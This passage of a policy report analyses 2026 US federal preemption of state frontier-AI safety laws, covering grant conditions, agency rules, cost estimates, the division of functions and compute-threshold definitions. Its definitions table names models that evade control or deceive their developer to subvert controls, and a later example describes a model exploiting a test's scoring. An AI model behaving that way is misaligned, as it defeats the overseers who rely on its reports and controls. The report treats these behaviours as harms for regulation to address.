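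Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel split two to one over California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the panel let the state require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the companies' own operations. It found that requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers probably violates the First Amendment. It reached the same conclusion about climate-related financial risks, because it thought reporting them would force companies to make predictive, subjective and possibly ideological judgments. The ruling is preliminary and open to further appeal.

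If courts applied this distinction to AI, they might treat some of the frontier laws' disclosure requirements differently from others. A report that someone stole a model's weights states a fact about the company's own operations, as an emissions report does, while a summary of how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe is a prediction, like a climate-risk report. California could answer that SB 53 requires developers to publish their own assessments, using their own thresholds, and doesn't require them to adopt the state's view of AI. It is hard to guess which comparison a court would prefer.

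xAI's trade-secret objection to AB 2013 would be weaker against SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and keeps them out of the state's own public reports, which reduces the risk of a claim that the state has taken property without paying for it.

The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a federal statute would not cure a First Amendment problem in a state law. If a court struck down California's compelled risk summaries, the same duty in a federal bill could be challenged on the same grounds. If that challenge succeeded, a federal ceiling might already have displaced the state duties that could have replaced the federal one.

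### The list of onerous laws and the broadband money

Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified onerous ones and those to refer to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 does not require models to alter truthful outputs, but officials who thought its risk summary requirement was unconstitutional could list it on the second ground.

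A place on the list has no legal effect on a state law, but the order ties federal money to it. Under the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, the federal government pays states to extend high-speed internet. The order directs Commerce, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the programme's "non-deployment" funds, the money left for purposes other than building networks. It also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could then qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it received the money.

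Congress may attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the conditions must be clear and related to the programme's purpose, and the sum cannot be so large that the state has no real choice. A BEAD condition on state AI laws may fail before these tests apply, because Congress did not include one when it created the programme in 2021, and Commerce probably cannot add one by itself.

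The order's drafters also seem to have expected trouble over relatedness, since they told Commerce to describe how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. The connection is weak for frontier safety laws, because a duty to report stolen model weights, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable.

A grant condition that survived in court would still not repeal the state law. If California promised not to enforce SB 53 in return for a grant, the promise would restrain its attorney general, but an employee punished for whistleblowing could still sue. The state could also enforce the law's duties again when the grant ended. The threat of losing grants has not visibly deterred the three states with frontier laws, whose governors have all signed AI safety legislation since the order.

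### Rules from the FCC and the FTC

Trump's order also enlists two agencies outside the cabinet departments. One is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications. Within 90 days of Commerce's list, the FCC's chairman was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

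An FCC rule on reporting and disclosure would come closer to the frontier laws than anything else in the order, because those laws consist mostly of such requirements. A valid rule would have the force of federal law and could displace them without a vote in Congress. But the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power over the subject. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied that principle to strike down the FCC's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules, because the commission had disclaimed the authority to make such rules itself. The commission would struggle to show that Congress gave it power over AI training, which is not obviously communication by wire or radio. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's list of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws named an executive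 order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no FCC rule.

The proposed statement comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump asked it to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The reasoning is that a state that requires a company to alter a true answer is requiring it to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids, so the company cannot obey both laws.

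The FTC's statement was due on 11 March. On 1 July the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft, which treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the act by then. In comments filed on 31 July, EPIC wrote, "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law."

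EPIC's answer is a little too broad. The ban on deception is a federal statute, so a state law that truly required deception would conflict with it regardless of the FTC's view. But a court would decide whether there was a conflict, and a policy statement is only the agency's opinion and binds no one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the case about drug labels, the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency's bare assertion that state lawsuits obstructed its work, so the FTC would need to show an actual conflict.

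It would be very hard to show a conflict with SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. None of them regulates what a model tells its users, and all three prohibit developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with the federal ban.

### Utah and the White House letter

In Utah the administration stopped a frontier safety bill without using any legal instrument. HB 286, written by Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Whistleblowers could have sued. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)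 reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's HB 286, which it viewed as "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate. The letter could not have voided HB 286 if it had passed, but it came from a Republican White House and reached Republican legislators while the bill was still pending. Apart from the plan for children, HB 286 contained little that California had not already enacted. Calling it unfixable therefore suggests that the White House objected to any state frontier law, not to particular clauses in this one.

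Pressure of this kind may not last beyond one session. On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for reasons other than his bill, but he is now a senator-elect in the chamber where it died and can reintroduce it in 2027.

Pressure has also failed. In May the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Matt Schruers's trade group, asked Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. State officials have also pushed back against Congress. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter on 16 June opposing the three-year freeze in the House discussion draft. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders for federal safety rules that would leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce both, according to Crowell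 & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### The framework, the voluntary reviews and the accord

Three other federal documents from 2026 do not set a national standard, though they are easy to mistake for one. The White House released the first, a legislative framework, on 20 March. The December order had called for such a proposal but excluded some subjects from it, including child safety laws, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI. The framework is a request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so the state laws it would preempt stay in force until Congress acts.

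The second is a June 2026 executive order on reviews of AI models, which the White House promoted in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The reviews are voluntary, so the order creates no federal duty that a state law could conflict with. A company that agrees to a review can still meet every deadline in SB 53.

The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. It is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names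 no common auditor or testing method. An executive order that Trump signed the same day changes the government's term for AI but does not change any statute.

The accord's promise of an outside auditor overlaps with the audit that Illinois will require from 2028. A company could comply with both, but only Illinois could seek a penalty if the company skipped the audit.

The accord may even strengthen state law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that did not sign. Courts judge ordinary negligence claims, which usually arise under state law, by whether the defendant acted reasonably, so someone injured by an AI system could cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

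## Deciding which functions go to which government

None of the executive branch's measures has displaced a state frontier law, so dividing the work is still up to Congress. Frontier safety involves several jobs, and a government that is good at one may be bad at another. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes scientists with security clearances, but a lawyer can sue a company that missed a reporting deadline.

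### Seven criteria

People who argue about the division usually appeal to one or more of seven criteria: whether the harm crosses state lines, which government has access to classified information, which can hire scarce technical staff, how much differing rules cost, what states learn by experimenting, how quickly each government can act, and how accountable each is to the people harmed.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, its March 2026 proposal to Congress, would bar states from regulating AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Harm could spread across state lines, since criminals with a stolen model could attack hospitals in every state, wherever the developer was. That is an argument for a federal minimum, which would stop a lax state from endangering its neighbours. But a stricter state protects its neighbours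 as well as itself. To justify barring stricter state rules, the White House would also have to show that they hurt people elsewhere, for example by delaying a useful model.

OpenAI's main argument for federal oversight is that the federal government has access to secrets. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, lists resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. His argument is persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may need to compare a model's answers with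 secret government knowledge. But most of the duties in the three state laws don't involve secrets, and officials don't need a security clearance to check whether a company has published its safety framework.

The federal government should also find it easier than the states to hire technical staff. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) argues that no state can match the federal capacity for complex regulation, and that Congress should start building expertise now because it cannot do so in a crisis. The federal government still lacks much of that capacity for AI. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and made it a regulator. But Bullock doubts that Commerce would treat the job as a priority under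 its current secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The White House and OpenAI disagree about which federal body should do the testing. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wants civilian scientists at CAISI to do it.

States have the better claim to experiment. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, states tried several approaches to frontier AI. The most demanding failed, and modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Congress has already benefited from these experiments. Bullock notes that the June draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

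So far, though, the states have learned much more about which rules can pass a legislature than about which rules make models safer. A developer that writes one framework to satisfy every state behaves the same way everywhere, so nobody can compare results in a state that requires audits with those in a state that does not.

Speed is an argument for both federal and state authority. A federal official can restrict a model nationwide within a day, but state legislatures have written rules for frontier AI while Congress has not. Keith reports that neither Doug Fiefia nor Alan Butler of EPIC, at the December panel in Washington, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

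Which government is accountable to the victims also depends on the harm. Someone defrauded with a deepfake can complain to a state attorney general, who answers to people in that state. The victims of a catastrophe could live anywhere in the country, and most would have no vote over the officials in Sacramento or Albany who had supervised the developer. Only the federal government answers to all of them. But if Congress removed the states' powers and the federal government then neglected to supervise developers, the victims would have no other government to turn to.

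### What a patchwork costs

The remaining criterion is the cost of divergent rules, and some estimates of it are very large. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

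CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reached the total by adding two amounts. The smaller, $39 billion, is a saving on consultants, accountants and other professional contractors, who would otherwise cost the government about $1.3 trillion over the decade. Wagener started with a figure from CCIA's own research, a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI. He then assumed, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, which gave him a 3% saving.

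The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener began with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He applied this gain to official GDP projections, which gave an extra $659 billion of output in 2035 alone. He then assumed the government would collect 17.3% of each year's gain in tax.

But the 1.5% measures the effect of generative AI, not of preemption. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Alexander Arnon, 2025) compares an economy that has generative AI with one that does not, and its calculation leaves out state regulation. Wagener relabelled the economy with AI as GDP "with federal preemption", and so credited preemption with everything that Arnon expects AI to add. That would be right only if state laws would otherwise wipe out the entire gain for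 ten years, but Wagener claims only that they would push "most" of it beyond the decade.

The two halves of the estimate are also inconsistent. If preemption raised adoption by 20% across the whole economy, as Wagener assumes for contractors, and AI's benefits rose in proportion, preemption would account for a sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion in tax instead of $561 billion. This smaller figure would still depend on the unsupported 20%, and it would cover all state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

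Outside estimates of AI's total effect on the federal budget are lower than CCIA's estimate for preemption alone. Arnon's group at Penn Wharton very tentatively expects AI to cut deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. The think tank Third Way, working partly from Penn Wharton's figures, expects AI to reduce federal debt by roughly $435 billion by 2035.

CCIA's estimate has also changed a lot. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener put the saving at up to $269 billion. He assumed then that AI would contribute a constant $120 billion a year, but in the later version he assumed the contribution would grow every year.

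Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warn that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They took a Common Sense Institute forecast that Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law would cut productivity by 1% and extended it to the whole country. That law, since repealed, did not address frontier safety. Their figure also doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws, because they modelled one law applied everywhere, and a single federal law with the same requirements would cost just as much.

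Counts of state AI bills can also mislead, partly because they cover AI laws of every kind. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. New York's legislators introduced 131 bills and enacted five, California's introduced 56 and enacted three, and Illinois's introduced 50 and enacted one. CCIA's data stop on 10 July 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier safety law, so its total of enacted bills includes none of the three frontier laws. AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation* gives later totals of 145 laws enacted in 2025 and 1,561 bills introduced by March 2026.

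There appears to be no independent estimate of what the three frontier laws cost developers. The cost is probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, because a company can use most of the same documents in all three states. Schruers has a stronger case about future conflicts between laws. He pointed out at the December panel that some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Frontier laws could eventually conflict in the same way. He also said that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, but that concern is less relevant here because the main duties in the frontier laws fall on large developers.

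Surveys don't settle the matter. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California. The Chamber's article does not give the wording of the questions, so readers cannot tell whether the questions mentioned any benefits of the rules. The results also concern businesses that use AI rather than the companies that train frontier models. Fiefia told the panel that public support for mandatory audits appears strong, but Keith's account cites no poll.

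### Dividing five functions

The criteria point towards sharing most functions, with a different split for each.

| Function | Federal government | States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Sets minimum content | Hold companies to what they publish | Judging the content takes more expertise than spotting a broken promise |
| Audits | Licenses auditors and sets their standards | Require audits until the federal system works | Auditors need technical skill and access to sensitive information |
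| Incident reporting | Looks for patterns across companies | Receive the same reports and respond locally | A second copy costs little |
| Emergency restriction of a model | Makes the decision | Pass on evidence of harm | The decision may need secret information and must apply nationwide |
| Rules on use | Covers uses that threaten national security | Make most of the rules | Harms are often local, and states can compare results |

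Federal standards could improve safety frameworks considerably. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general description of its practices. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more, whereas the June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for frameworks. New York's new office can make some rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as Commerce could. He may be underestimating the office, since developers' fees will help pay for its staff. In any case, a state can punish a company for breaking its published promises without deciding what a good framework should contain.

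The main difficulty with audits is that developers pay their own auditors. Bullock predicts that under the Illinois law auditors will compete to be the least demanding, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would stop them. The June draft would have let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licenses and regulate conflicts of interest. At the panel, Schruers said legislators first have to decide what an audit measures, and he suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

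OpenAI would like Congress to take charge of technical assessments, so that the same rules cover assessors' qualifications and their access to highly sensitive information. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, nevertheless endorsed California's SB 813 as a start until Congress legislates. Letting states go first makes sense because a federal audit system would take time to build. According to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the July bill would instead displace state laws immediately, even though the private audit market meant to replace them would take years to set up.

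Incident reports are easier to share. Federal analysts could compare reports from several companies with intelligence about foreign hackers, and a state's emergency services could prepare for local consequences. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, which matters when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the company send the states a version without the technical details.

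The federal government has already restricted frontier models in an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The ban had also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

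A single state could not have done this. Its order would have left the models available in the other 49 states, and its officials might not have seen the intelligence needed to justify it. But Commerce had to use export-control powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI, and Bullock objects that Anthropic received no due process. An emergency power therefore belongs with the federal government, under a statute that specifies what officials must find, how long an order lasts and how a company can appeal.

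The two companies disagree about whether government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release but never block one, and would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

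There is more agreement about rules on how AI is used. OpenAI would leave youth protection and AI education to the states, and Anthropic would leave them child safety and consumer protection. States can also learn more from experimenting with these rules than with rules on frontier models, because schools, employers and insurers can follow different rules in different states, and researchers can compare the results.

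### The line between development and use

Many proposals would have the federal government regulate how companies develop models and the states regulate how people use them. A developer could hardly follow fifty sets of training rules for one model, whereas people use it in particular places, often under state laws that already govern medicine, insurance or schools. The principle is easy to understand, and it would leave states most of the subjects that their voters complain about.

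The White House's version leaves states less than that. They could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and control their own use of AI and the siting of data centres. But they could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with a model. States would lose their power over AI development, and the White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

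A bigger problem is that developers often build safeguards into a model because of how people will use it. Suppose a state requires companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The law applies to use, but a company may have to retrain the model to comply. Bullock thinks the June draft, which covered state laws "specifically regulating" development, might have displaced laws of this kind, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act.

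He bases this on how courts have read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring states from regulating slaughterhouses preempted California's ban on selling certain pork, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. A court could likewise treat a rule about chatbots as a command to developers.

Whether a state law counts as regulating use or development might then depend on engineering. If one company could comply by filtering its chatbot's answers and another had to retrain its model, the same law would regulate use for the first and development for the second. A new filtering technique could change a law's classification even if its text stayed the same.

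Other cases are just as hard to classify. A hospital that adjusts a model's weights for its own patients is both training the model and using it. A frontier developer that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one is also doing both, and this is one of the activities that most worry people who study catastrophic risk. Texas bans developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. That law regulates development solely because of an intended use, and Bullock expects the June draft would have displaced it.

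This was a large part of the case that 203 state lawmakers made against the June draft. Senator Mike Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The lawmakers feared losing state laws on training with copyrighted works or child abuse images, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on privacy. They also complained that the draft offered no federal framework in exchange. The draft did offer one for catastrophic risk, with rules on transparency, incident reports and audits. But those rules would not have replaced the state laws the lawmakers wanted to keep, so their complaint was fair for those subjects.

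Dividing authority by subject avoids many of these problems. OpenAI proposes that a comprehensive federal framework preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks." Anthropic's policy framework (2026) would limit preemption to functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Bullock calls the approach "one-to-one preemption," meaning that Congress would displace state rules on catastrophic risk only by enacting federal rules on the same topics. A state law on children and chatbots would then survive even if it forced a company to retrain its model.

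Dividing authority by subject still requires a precise definition of the subject. ARI warns that loose drafting in the July bill could extend a clause meant for catastrophic risk to state laws that protect patients and consumers.

### What the states should get in return

People who agree on how to divide authority still disagree about what Congress must enact before it displaces state law. In January, Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for temporary preemption while Congress develops a national framework, arguing that fragmented rules threaten national security. This would remove state protections first and rely on Congress to replace them later. It would also give companies less reason to support a federal law, because they would already be free of the state rules they dislike.

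Fiefia objected at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft included a three-year freeze. ARI points out that the preemption clause in the July bill has no end date, so his objection applies to that bill with more force.

Anthropic sets stricter conditions for accepting preemption. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and its framework adds that obeying the federal rules should not shield a developer from liability under state law. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, but it wants states to pass matching laws in the meantime, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic wants states to raise their standards, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a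 Politico report. OpenAI's approach would make a national law easier to write, while Anthropic's would give Congress stronger rules to copy but make it harder to keep state laws consistent.

Some campaigners reject the exchange. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, accepts that parts of the June draft were worthwhile but argues that Congress can pass them without banning state regulation. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) reports over 130 signatory organisations and quotes their alternative, a "strong federal floor" on which states could build. They are right that better federal testing does not require weaker state law, but the two may be harder to separate politically. Rep. Obernolte accepted new federal duties as part of a deal that included preemption, and the president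 could veto a bill without preemption.

Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. This would protect the public well at first, and companies would have little to object to while state and federal duties matched. But a state could later add a duty compatible with federal law, and companies would have to obey it. Schruers told the panel that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler's plan would keep the national approach harmonised only as long as no state went further than federal law.

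## Defining the models, developers and harms covered

Any federal or state statute on frontier AI safety has to define which models, companies and dangers it covers. If federal and state definitions differ, a company can owe heavy duties to one government and light ones to the other for the same model.

The table compares the definitions in the July bill, whose text is on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, with those in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315. The three state laws' definitions are almost identical, so the main contrast is between the states and the July bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws a "common state-level regulatory model".

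| | July bill | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months | Over $500 million in revenue in the last calendar year | Same as California | Same as California |
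| Very large developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months | No such tier | No such tier | No such tier |
| Catastrophic risk: deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 from one incident | Same | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk: property damage | Over $1 billion from one incident | Same | Same | Same |
| Listed cause: help with weapons | Help that is not publicly available, with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Same as California | Same as California |
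| Listed cause: the model's own conduct | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control | Same | Same | Same |
| Reportable: theft of or tampering with model weights | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California |
| Reportable: loss of control | Always | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California |
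| Reportable: model deceives its developer to subvert controls | If this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Same | Same | Same |
| Reportable: harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Always | Same | Same | Same |

### Which models and companies count

Engineers often estimate training computation by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on, then by six. A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Under all four texts, the total also includes computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

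It is less clear how the definitions treat a company that modifies somebody else's model. California and New York require a frontier developer to have itself used, or to intend to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Illinois and the July bill omit that wording, so, read literally, they could cover a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a published model already above 10^26 operations. The reference to intention also makes clear that the California and New York laws apply to a company halfway through its first large training run, before the run passes the threshold.

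New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's law has neither limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out. The July bill has no exemption for universities either.

The July bill has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework, and register with the Commerce Department. A very large developer would also have to hire a federally licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards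 are good enough.

Under the July bill, AI spending includes the cost of developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, but apparently not the cost of running a finished model for customers. Many companies use the same chips for development and for serving customers, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost between them. A company near a threshold could therefore change tiers by changing how it divides that cost in its accounts.

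### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies show how much the tiers differ. Alder is a start-up that sells access to its own model. Birch is a retail group with a small AI laboratory. Cedar is an established AI company that keeps its models small.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train its largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $300 million | $40 billion | $6 billion |
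| Revenue, last 36 months | $450 million | $115 billion | $13 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $2 billion | $900 million | $11 billion |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developer, not large | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| July bill | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, not large | Not covered |

Alder would have to publish a safety framework under the July bill, but no state law would require one because Alder's revenue is below $500 million. Birch's revenue from its shops makes it a large developer in all three states, but it spends too little on AI to be one under the July bill. The federal test seems better here, because a company's spending on AI is more closely related to the danger of its models than its revenue from groceries is.

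Cedar spends more on AI than the other two combined but has no duties under any of the laws, because none of its models passes 10^26 operations. If it put another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning into its largest model, that model's training total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. Cedar would then be a large developer in the three states and a very large one under the July bill.

Revenue tests also leave out companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million in three years would be in the lowest tier everywhere. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft put the $50 million revenue test in the definition of a frontier developer, so the laboratory would have had no frontier duties under that draft.

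The July bill also probably contains a drafting mistake. All four texts count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The state laws include both direct and indirect control. The July bill mentions only control "through an intermediary", so if Birch owned its laboratory directly, the laboratory could argue that Birch's revenue did not count. Congress could fix this by copying the states' wording.

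### Why training compute is a weakening proxy

Legislators chose training compute because they wanted to regulate the most capable models and capability is hard to measure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 described the bill's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". For years the expensive models generally were the powerful ones, and a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use.

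Under SB 53, the state officials who review the law's definitions must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on advance knowledge and fairly well on simplicity. It does worse on verification because developers have published few training figures for their 2026 models, so an outsider could not reliably tell a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

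The link between compute and capability is also weakening, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens this way would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the model could have much of the larger one's capability. None of the four definitions clearly counts the computation that went into the larger model toward the smaller model's total.

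The definitions include computation used for reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, whether the model was training on web pages or practising how to break into computers. Two models with equal totals could therefore have very different dangerous skills. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning also goes into generating attempts that the developer then scores. The statutes do not specify whether to count that computation or only the computation used to adjust the model's weights afterwards.

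Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards the threshold. A customer with a large budget may therefore have a more dangerous system than a customer with a small budget using the same model.

The California Legislature anticipated part of this, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But it left the threshold at 10^26 operations, so a company like Cedar will stay outside the law until the legislature acts on that finding.

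### Capability tests and rules for whole companies

A statute could instead cover any model that passes a test of dangerous capability. This addresses the danger more directly, and it would cover a distilled model that performed as well as a large one. But a developer cannot test a model properly until much of its training is done, so a capability test comes too late to determine which developers must protect model weights during training.

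The result of a test can also depend heavily on how the evaluator scores it. Suppose an evaluator measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, in hours of work for a skilled person. In some runs, the model exploits the scoring system instead of doing the task. The evaluator might get 12 hours by counting those runs as failures and 100 hours by counting them as successes.

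A law covering models that scored above 24 hours would exclude this invented model if it used the lower figure, but would easily cover it if it used the higher one. The lower figure is a reasonable guide for an employer who wants honest work, but it may be the wrong one for a safety regulator, because a model that reaches its goal by breaking the rules could be more dangerous than one that fails. Congress would need to specify both the test and how to score it, or name an agency to do so. Any fixed test would need replacing as models became too capable for it to measure.

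Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. A law could cover every company that spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years, along with all of its models, including small ones and those it uses only internally. Cedar could not escape such a law by distilling. But the law would not cover a company that spent far less, even if it fine-tuned a published model into something dangerous.

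The company tiers in the July bill and the state laws apply only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. Congress could extend the law to companies that spend above a set amount, whatever compute they use. It could also keep the compute threshold as an early warning and let a regulator add models below it that tests showed to be dangerous. Most developers would still know in advance whether the law covered them. The regulator would need a fair procedure for disputed results, since a developer could cite whichever test favoured it.

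### A threshold that can only rise

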